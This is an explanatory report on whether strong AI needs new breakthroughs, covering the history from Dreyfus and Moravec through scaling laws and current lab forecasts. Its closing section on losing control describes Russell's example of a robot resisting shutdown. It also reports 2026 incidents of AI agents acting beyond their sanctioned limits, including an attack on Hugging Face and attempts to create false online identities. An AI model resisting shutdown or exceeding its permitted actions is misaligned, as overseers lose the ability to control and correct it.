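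He thought intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and operations on that knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be big. He mentioned ideas that might need a hundred person-years of programming or a billion bits of memory (about 125 megabytes). On this view, money and skilled people were scarcer than fundamental ideas.

Computers gained the memory they had lacked, but nobody managed to write down common sense. According to a report from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, McCarthy lectured at the 1984 convention of the American AI association on his 30-year effort to give computers common sense. Afterwards he sat rubbing his eyes, half listening, while a software firm's employee demonstrated a product called the Automated Reasoning Tool.

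### Why some later readers sided with Dreyfus

Historians of AI disagree about Dreyfus. Muehlhauser expected to side with those who thought Dreyfus was badly misinformed, but after reading the 1965 report he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, and "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that the few researchers who replied to Dreyfus often misrepresented him. Muehlhauser did not set out his reasons point by point, and he acknowledged having fifty years of hindsight.

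Later history supports much of this judgement. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s soon proved useless outside carefully simplified problems. Symbolic programs handled language and everyday knowledge as poorly as Dreyfus had predicted.

Papert nevertheless found real mistakes in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from programs that had played only a handful of games and were probably full of bugs, running on what Papert called the "puny machines" of the first decade of computing. He never asked the obvious question of whether a machine with a million times the capacity might do better. More powerful machines later did do better at some of the tasks he discussed, above all chess.

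### The first-step fallacy and expert systems

Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. People later called this mistake the first-step fallacy. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, defined it as assuming that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine.

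Bar-Hillel had explained how the mistake comes about in translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first years and concluded that a working system was close, but they had solved the easy problems first, and the few that remained were very hard. The inventor Danny Hillis saw much the same thing at MIT's AI laboratory, which seemed to be growing explosively when he visited in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, the methods behind its simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

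Still, an early success is sometimes a real first step. Papert compared Greenblatt's chess program to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds and was a poor guide to what aeroplanes would do. Neither the tree analogy nor the aeroplane analogy helps much in predicting progress, because one has to know why the first attempt worked and whether the same cause will keep working at a larger scale.

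The question came up again in the 1980s with expert systems, symbolic programs that hold specialists' rules for one narrow task. Some were valuable, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986. Investors and journalists began to expect much more. In a second *Fortune* article, in 1984, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale argued that expert systems relied largely on programming techniques about 20 years old, which had become practical only because computing power was cheaper. They thought major advances would need new breakthroughs in programming.

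*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a conference panel from the same year, at which Schank described a property developer who had asked him to help set up an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought these programs already contained everything an expert knows, and Schank had to explain that nobody knew how to do that yet. Schank also said that ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak warned him that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now thought he might not manage it in fifty. Schank had started companies of his own, so his criticism of commercial AI is unlikely to have come from ignorance or envy.

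In *Where's the AI*, Schank also described a belief, common among investors and people who wrote to him, that someone might find the secret of AI in a garage and simply put it into a machine. He suspected that some connectionists, who worked on neural networks, believed it too.

Minsky and Schank were right that expert systems would not grow into strong AI, but the age of the techniques was weak evidence for this. Deep learning took off in the early 2010s using backpropagation, which was at least 25 years old by then and had become practical largely because computing power was cheaper.

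### Objections to computers and objections to rules

Taube meant his argument from Gödel's theorem to apply to every kind of machine. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. But as Muehlhauser points out, the human brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, and Taube never explains why a machine could not be too. The theorem also limits only what a consistent system can prove, and a machine that guesses and makes mistakes, as people do, need not be consistent. Taube had a more promising argument that translation takes intuition, because words in different languages do not match one to one, but he relied on Gödel's theorem to argue that computers can't have intuition.

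Dreyfus's position is harder to classify. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations that describe its physics and chemistry. His only objections to this were that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. So he could not consistently hold that being digital rules out any kind of intelligent behaviour, yet he also wrote that the digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition".

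Papert answered this with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. In either equation alone, you need y to find x and x to find y, but anyone who has done school algebra can solve the two together. A computer stores exact symbols, but they can stand for something still undecided.

Most of the other objections apply only when a programmer has to supply the knowledge. Somebody had to write down the size of a playpen, decide which logical operations were essential, or tell a program which features of a letter to look for. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who surveyed pattern recognition at the time, complained that no program could generate its own features, so programmers' ingenuity would always limit the results. These were serious objections to symbolic AI, but they apply much less to a system that learns its own features from examples. Bar-Hillel made this exception himself, limiting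 his doubts about high-quality translation to machines that could not learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word".

The essay *Mindless Machines*, an attack on the claims made for expert systems, shows how easily the two kinds of objection can be confused. It states that most expertise depends on human qualities that no machine can ever mimic, then predicts that no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts. The prediction is about one method, so even if it were true, it would not support the broader claim.

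Dreyfus foresaw that someone might appeal to learning, and he tried to rule it out. If you point at a table and say "brown" to a child who has no language yet, the child can't tell from that alone whether you mean the colour, the shape or the table itself. Following Wittgenstein, Dreyfus held that the child works it out by sharing some of the teacher's goals and activities, and concluded that learning a language already requires the abilities that computers lack. This may be a good account of how children learn language, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to learn it. The argument takes up about two pages of the 1965 report and is the part that bears most directly on today's systems.

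## The case that few breakthroughs remain, or none

McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for strong AI but that the necessary ideas were missing. His student Hans Moravec, working in the same laboratory, concluded the opposite. In the early 1970s Moravec was programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of images, and the machine was far too slow to do it in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls concluding that doing the work of a whole nervous system was even further out of reach, and that AI needed enormously more speed and memory.

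If Moravec was right, AI lacked sufficient hardware rather than the conceptual breakthroughs that sceptics thought it needed. Other researchers accept that one or two discoveries are missing but still expect strong AI within about ten years.

### Moravec's extrapolation from the retina

To forecast when computers would be powerful enough, Moravec needed a figure for the brain. He started from the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina reports edges and movements in about a million patches of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

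1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the human retina would take 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. He extrapolated from the long fall in the price of computing and concluded that home computers would have this much power before 2030.

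The weak point is extrapolating from the retina, which has a simple, fixed job, to the rest of the brain. Moravec offered Deep Blue as a check. Its chess play matched that of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate way to measure that, so the agreement does little to support his estimate. His figure had also risen a hundredfold since the 1970s, as he changed from counting switching operations to scaling up from the retina, first by number of neurons and then by volume.

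Errors of this size matter less when computing power grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the forecast a little over three years too early.

Moravec's more interesting argument is that AI researchers long lacked computing power. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. The first laboratories used the largest machines of their day, but later ones had less money for each group and bought cheaper computers of about the same speed. By Moravec's measure, researchers spent thirty years trying to produce human intelligence on hardware with barely the power of an insect's nervous system. Their computing power then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs began to recognise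 speech and drive long distances.

If machines were too weak to show whether an idea worked, then most of the fifty years of disappointment that sceptics cite provide little evidence that many ideas are missing.

The hardware forecast was close. By 2025 a graphics card costing about 2,000 dollars could do roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the instructions Moravec was counting. The largest supercomputers had passed that figure about twenty years earlier, and nobody knew how to make them think like a person. So brain-sized computing power was not enough by itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that forecasters assume rather than demonstrate the link between that power and AGI.

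### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more and more computation work best in the long run, the two most important being search and learning. Researchers, he wrote, keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs instead. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler approach with much more computation overtakes it.

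Sutton thought researchers made this mistake because they planned as though the available computing power were fixed. It is nearly fixed within a single project, but it grows massively over a slightly longer period.

Sutton's examples include chess, where most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. Computer Go followed a similar pattern about twenty years later. In a 1970s DARPA speech recognition competition, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical programs that did far more computation won. Computer vision researchers likewise gave up hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes for networks that learn almost everything from images.

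McCarthy had defined the basic job of AI research as finding the mechanisms of intelligence and programming them. Sutton replies, in effect, that the contents of a mind are endlessly complicated, so researchers should build only the methods by which a machine can find them for itself. That would leave people far fewer discoveries to make, but still some, because somebody had to invent backpropagation and the statistical methods that won in speech recognition. Sutton also chose cases in which computation had won, and did not look for problems where more of it had made no difference.

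People often cite the essay in support of large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Sutton was doubtful when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. He said that language models use massive computation but get their knowledge from people, and that the amount of text on the internet is limited. He expected systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

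Patel replied that the two approaches could work together. Imitating people gives a model sensible first attempts, and it can then learn from the ones that succeed, as models had done in competition mathematics. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, since a machine can work out the consequences of an assumption by computation but has to learn by experience what happens in the physical world. He admitted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly. There is support for his view in Go, where a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games beat the original by 100 games to nil. But Go, unlike most jobs, has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times.

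### What scaling laws predict

The case for language models rests on a more exact finding. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

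In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, among them Dario Amodei, found that loss falls in a very regular way as models get larger and train on more data with more computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in 2022. If developers divide their computing power well between a larger model and more data, the relationship is

L(C) = E + k / C^γ

- **L(C)** is the loss of a model trained with an amount of computation C, counted in arithmetic operations.
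- **E** is the loss that would remain however much computation anyone used, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann's team estimated it at about 1.69.
- **k** is a constant that researchers fit to the measurements. It sets how large the removable part of the loss is.
- **γ** sets how fast that part shrinks. The same estimates imply a value of about 0.15, so ten times as much computation cuts the removable part by about 30%.

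The formula gives a loss of about 1.93 for the roughly 6 × 10²³ operations DeepMind used to train its 2022 model Chinchilla, and about 1.81 for a hundred times as much computation.

A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before training it, which makes spending money on scale much less risky than spending it on research. But the formula predicts only the loss. Nobody can tell from losses of 1.93 and 1.81 whether the second model will be able to check a contract or find a bug that the first one missed. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 82%. A steady improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new ability. A low loss on existing text also doesn't show that a model can keep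 learning after its training ends.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down. They also report that over the past decade, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of training methods by about three. These factors multiply to a little over 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computation.

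The growth in efficiency may be the best evidence that strong AI needs no further breakthroughs. According to Genewein and colleagues, it comes mostly from many small ideas that add up, and less from a few large ones. Progress from hundreds of small ideas is much easier to forecast than a single major breakthrough. But we can't tell from the trend whether small improvements will ever add up to an ability that current methods lack altogether, and spending can't grow two and a half times a year indefinitely.

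### Who expects known methods to be enough

Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known defender of this view. Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of a "scaling maximalist" in a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people revised. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He also said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

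In addition to larger training runs, Amodei counts on models that are good at programming and research to help produce the next generation, which will be better at both. Someone who holds this view can accept that ideas are missing and still expect strong AI very soon, because models may find them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also combine scaling with automated research.

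OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". On that view no breakthroughs remain, at least for AGI as Brockman understands it.

Amodei and Brockman know more than almost any outsider about unreleased models, but their companies depend on investors who believe them. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

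### Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has much the same commercial interest but is less confident in scaling. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would bet against it. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they would be the whole of it.

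Hassabis put continual learning first on his list. A language model's connections stop changing when its training ends. It can use a document only by holding the text in a temporary store called the context window, and it keeps nothing it learned once the conversation ends. Hassabis wanted models that change with experience, and said nobody had yet worked out how to do this. He also listed better long-term reasoning and planning, and better memory, which would keep what matters instead of storing everything. Kahn's account of Hassabis's remarks at Davos also includes the ability to learn from just a few examples.

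Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. Kahn also reports that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade". That roughly agrees with the first estimate if it meant within ten years, but is hard to reconcile with it if it meant by 2030.

He sets an unusually high standard for AGI, requiring every cognitive ability that people have, including those of Einstein and Mozart, as well as physical skill. He wants a system that can come up with an important new conjecture, not just prove an existing one. Even the Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent results solved a problem that people had posed. Much of the gap between his dates and Brockman's therefore comes from their different definitions of AGI.

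### Why needing breakthroughs is compatible with ten years

The table uses the simple model of waiting times from earlier in this report to show how quickly discoveries would have to come for someone to believe both that some are missing and that ten years may be enough. The middle column gives the average wait per discovery that would make the chance of having them all within ten years 50%. The last column gives that chance if each discovery takes 29 years on average, the gap between the two major advances that srconstantin counted, neural networks in 1957 and backpropagation in 1986.

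| Discoveries needed, one after another | Average wait that gives a 50% chance in ten years | Chance in ten years if the average wait is 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.4 years | 29% |
| Two | 6.0 years | 5% |
| Five | 2.1 years | under 0.01% |

Hassabis's forecast is reasonable if the missing ideas are about as hard to find as the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. He counts it among several inventions that Google and DeepMind made in ten years. His forecast is too optimistic if the ideas are as hard to find as backpropagation, but a single 29-year gap from when the field was tiny is poor evidence about the present.

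Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is much more critical of current methods. He said at Davos that language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Yet in 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues, he had said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and warned that it could take much longer. So a person can reject the leading approach and still think strong AI might be fairly close.

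### Sutskever and the shortage of ideas

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, and left in 2024 to found a research company, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had moved from an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, to an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit" because everyone had started doing the same thing.

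The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that Sutskever corrected people who took his remarks to mean that progress was about to stop. He wrote that scaling would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

Sutskever thinks the missing part is generalisation, the ability to apply what was learned to new cases. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. But people also learn programming and advanced mathematics quickly and reliably, and evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for those. He concludes that the human brain has a better general method of learning, and that it must be possible to build one because people have it.

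A rough calculation with Moravec's figure supports him. At 100 trillion operations a second, a brain does about 10²³ operations in thirty years. Outside estimates for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 200 times as many. Either the brain uses computation far better than our methods do, or Moravec's figure is much too low. Sutskever allows that the figure may be too low, and says that building such a system might then be harder.

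He has some reason to think good ideas could come quickly, because testing an idea takes far less computing power than building the best product. The network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Investors seem to agree. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 research-first companies, founded over a two-year period, that had raised a combined 23 billion dollars.

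Sutskever won't say what his own idea is, so outsiders can't judge it. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that his company had a model whose connections keep changing as it reads. That would be a large step towards continual learning, but the report relied on unnamed experts and second-hand accounts.

### Can anyone know the list is complete?

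Some researchers thought strong AI was a practical goal long before language models. In 2007 Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel introduced a collection of papers on AGI by answering the objections they heard most often. They replied that arguments for the impossibility of AGI usually assume too narrow a view of what a computer can do. Others had objected that specialised programs would always do better. Wang and Goertzel granted that a specialised program may well win at a task defined in advance, but thought a general system was worth having for unforeseen problems.

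Wang and Goertzel also disagreed with researchers who expected ordinary AI research to produce strong AI anyway, by solving vision, language and planning separately and then combining the results. The two doubted that the parts would fit together, since different groups had built them on different assumptions. They thought some people should work on the whole system from the start, and did not accept that it was too early to try.

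This is a good defence of doing the research, because people can only find out what a complete system lacks by trying to build one, but it is a weaker reason to expect success soon. Goertzel suggested in 2006 that ten years might be enough if people really tried. Nobody made an effort on the scale he wanted, so his forecast never had a fair test, but neither his design nor Wang's became the basis of today's leading systems.

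Sceptics ask the optimists how anyone could know that the list of missing ideas is complete. Bar-Hillel had seen translation researchers solve the easy problems and only then discover how hard the rest were. Hassabis's own list has changed. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses, and a year later he put continual learning first. Some of these problems are old, with papers on hierarchical learning going back to the early 1990s.

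Hassabis, Sutton and Sutskever agree in part, since all three want machines that keep learning from experience. But they list abilities, and nobody knows how many new ideas each ability needs. Continual learning might take three separate discoveries, or one discovery about generalisation might provide most of the listed abilities at once. Some may need no new idea.

The objection should make an optimist only somewhat less confident. Suppose two discoveries are missing and each takes six years on average, which gives about an even chance of having both within ten years. Suppose there is also a one-in-three chance that three more are needed that nobody has noticed yet, each taking just as long. The chance of having everything needed within ten years then falls from about 50% to 34%. To bring it close to zero, a sceptic needs positive evidence that the list is long or that the discoveries on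 it will take a long time.

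## The case that strong AI is the wrong goal

Hassabis, Sutton and Sutskever disagree about what strong AI still needs, but all three want to build it. Other researchers think it is a poor goal, whether or not anyone makes the missing discoveries. Some think certain decisions belong to people. Others think imitating people is bad science, or that society needs other systems more. The objection that now gets the most attention is that a general system acting on its own might escape human control.

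### Decisions that belong to people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the moral objection partly through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It played a psychotherapist interviewing a new patient, mostly by turning the patient's typed statements into questions. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of Weizenbaum's later book, reports that Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem. Many people took it for a general solution to getting computers to understand language. He thought no such solution was possible, because the meaning of everyday talk depends so much on its context.

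Weizenbaum's argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) doesn't depend on machines failing. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, if only by flipping coins in a very sophisticated way, and that some of the results might be correct. He argued that they still "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their answers on grounds that nobody should accept.

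Weizenbaum relied on a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's short guide to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a calculation that someone can eventually program, while choosing takes judgement, which includes emotions and other non-numerical factors. A program can estimate from past cases how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but on this view, whether to take that risk so that the prisoner can visit a dying parent is a choice. Weizenbaum thought more intelligence would not help, since a computer's intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History).

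The best reply is that refusing to use the machine also harms people. Judges get tired, and they treat similar cases differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grant in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect AI systems as they affect people, but add that language models are inconsistent in their own ways. If a program sent fewer innocent people to prison than judges do, a rule against using it would leave more innocent people in prison than using it would.

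Weizenbaum could answer that a defendant is owed a decision by someone who can understand what prison means and take responsibility for the sentence. This argument is strong in a courtroom but much weaker for a medical scan, where most patients just want the right answer. So the moral argument supports reserving particular roles for people, but it is not by itself a reason to avoid building a machine that could fill them.

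Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to leave some work undone, and he offered two criteria for choosing it, which the education writer Stephen Downes quotes and finds weak. The first ruled out projects whose very idea ought to disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The second ruled out projects that could easily be seen to have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it easy to monitor telephone calls. Speech recognition has made monitoring easier, but it also lets people who cannot type write letters and gives deaf people live captions. Almost any important invention would fail the second test, but it fits strong AI better than speech recognition, because a mistake with a more capable machine could be much harder to undo.

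### Imitating people

Many researchers took Turing's imitation game as a goal for the field. Their colleagues Hayes and Ford called this actively harmful in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995).

Their first complaint was that the game is a badly designed experiment, because it is set up to find no difference between the machine and a person. If a judge cannot tell them apart, either the machine is very good or the judge asked the wrong questions, and the result doesn't show which. The game also can't measure partial progress. A player who gives the wrong impression in 10% of what it says will almost always lose, so a program could improve enormously and still fail.

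The game also rewards deceit. The winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's idea, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs of information. Hayes and Ford concluded that the test requires "an artificial con artist".

It is also unclear why anyone would want such a machine, since there is no shortage of people and computers are often valuable because they are so unlike us. Hayes and Ford wrote that reproducing human intelligence is "unnecessary for the science and insufficient for the technology", and compared the field to early aviation. For centuries inventors tried to copy feathers and flapping, which made sense when birds were the only things known to fly. The Wright brothers instead separated the problems of power, lift and stability and solved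 them one at a time, with devices no bird has. The theory of flight advanced quickly only once engineers had artificial wings to experiment on, and that theory then helped to explain the gull's wing.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad had already defended the opposite view in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992). He argued that the aim was to test theories of the mind, not to fool a judge. A theory of the mind should enable us to build something that can do everything people can do, and if the result falls short, the theory has left something out. This is a reasonable demand on psychology, which has to explain people in particular, but it is less clear why an engineer should accept it. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) sided with Hayes and Ford in wanting computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

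The objection is only to building a replica of a person. A machine could solve problems as generally as a person without passing for one, and Hayes and Ford looked forward to superhumanly intelligent tools that would extend people's abilities. They also defended narrow programs against the charge of being "idiot savants", saying they would happily own several for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns. But the comparison with flight does little to show that narrow programs are better than general ones.

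Hayes and Ford underestimated imitation as a method. Language models learn by predicting what people wrote, and they have been extremely useful, though they are not much like people. Hayes and Ford had predicted that a machine assembled from AI techniques would be "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others". That describes today's models well, though the two did not expect imitation to produce them.

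### Partnership instead of replacement

J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who passed on the Air Force group's caution about thinking machines, had a different kind of machine in mind. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during the working hours he regarded as devoted to thinking. He spent about 85% of them getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the understanding of speech. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

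Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a close partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very rare situations that no program covered. Computers would search, calculate and plot, and would test the hypotheses against data. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes relationships like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other.

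Licklider made a good case that useful work need not wait for strong AI, and that the years before it arrived might be the most creative in history, although he was the only subject of his study and hoped he was not typical. He did not call strong AI undesirable. He conceded to its enthusiasts that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

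Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, shared this preference and criticised the field in his 2018 essay *Artificial intelligence — the revolution hasn't happened yet*. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) describes the essay as a call for less hype and for a human-centred engineering discipline. Jordan wrote that success at imitating human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the most important problems, which concern both large networks of computers, data and devices and tools that support people.

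Jordan's example came from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus, and a geneticist told the couple that these raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. A further test could settle the question but had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan looked up the study behind the warning and found that British researchers had done it a decade earlier with a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the spots were probably just noise picked up by the newer, sharper machine. The couple declined the test and had a healthy girl. Jordan worried about the many other families who had heard the same warning.

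That mistake occurred because hospitals had no system for recording where a statistic came from and checking that it still applied to their own equipment, not because of a lack of humanlike intelligence. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, was broadly sympathetic to Jordan's essay. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"* (2019), she credits him with showing that many people had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering.

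Later events weakened the practical reason more than the others. In 2018, each job still seemed to need its own carefully designed program. But a single language model, trained for no particular job, can now find papers, convert measurements to a common scale and write the code for a graph, which is nearly everything Licklider wanted help with. General systems have turned out to be an easy way to get narrow tools. Jordan was still right that they are not sufficient. A model might well detect that two ultrasound machines differ in resolution, but somebody has to give it both specifications and make sure the warning reaches the clinic.

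### AGI as the field's guiding goal

A more recent objection is to AGI as a research goal, regardless of when it might be achieved. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

- **Illusion of consensus.** People who use the same word suppose that they share a goal.
- **Bad science.** Nobody can refute a claim about progress towards something that nobody has defined.
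- **Presumed neutrality.** A definition of intelligence looks technical, but it contains judgements about which abilities are worth having.
- **Goal lottery.** Money or luck can select a goal that has little else to recommend it. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and its agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to at least 100 billion dollars in profits.
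- **Generality debt.** Developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for. Researchers use "general" in at least eight senses and seldom say which they mean.
- **Exclusion.** Few universities can afford the computing power, so companies set the goals, often without asking the people or disciplines their systems will affect.

The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and involving more people in choosing them. Computing power, for example, could go to a range of approaches instead of mostly to the pursuit of AGI. The history of deep learning supports this advice. Most researchers neglected it for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, and the field would have lost a great deal if everyone had done the same. Researchers evidently have some sympathy for other priorities, since most respondents to a 2025 survey by the American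 AI association ranked acceptable risks and benefits above the direct pursuit of AGI.

One could keep the goal of AGI and define it better. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, have proposed levels of AGI modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But they reply that people like the goal of AGI because it unites the field behind one vision, and they object to the field having a single vision.

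The paper does not test whether groups that pursue AGI do worse science than others, and DeepMind is at least one awkward case for its argument. The company, which was founded to build general intelligence, produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. The AlphaFold team worked on one precise problem with an agreed test, as the paper recommends. But the organisation that paid for the work was pursuing AGI, so a group can evidently have that goal and still work on specific problems.

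### Losing control

Strong AI raises a safety concern because a system with almost any goal will do better at it with more money, information and computing power, and can't reach it if somebody switches the system off. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer fetch the coffee. The robot could resist without hating people or having a survival instinct, as long as it planned well enough to see the obstacle and was general enough to find a way round it that its designers had not thought of.

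Autonomy, the freedom to act without a person's approval, makes such a plan dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues rank AI agents, systems that make and carry out their own plans, by how much control their users give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then when to continue or stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers can no longer anticipate every security breach at this level, and that nobody should build systems that write and run code beyond limits people have set. As a warning about automation, they cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

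The recommendation is better than some of the argument for it. Mitchell and colleagues assessed the risks by reviewing research, product descriptions and news reports, but did not measure accident rates. They say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, yet in their own analysis, agents become more helpful, and potentially more efficient, as autonomy rises. Companies sell such agents because of this added usefulness.

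Generality and autonomy are also different properties. A machine that answered any question as well as a person, and did nothing else, would be strong AI with very little autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues say that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it. But autonomy is easy to add to a general model. A programmer can connect the model to a computer, let it run commands and feed the results back to it in a few dozen lines of code.

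By 2026 there were real examples, not only thought experiments, of capable AI agents breaking out of the limits their developers set. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face and 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including attempts to create false online identities. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe.

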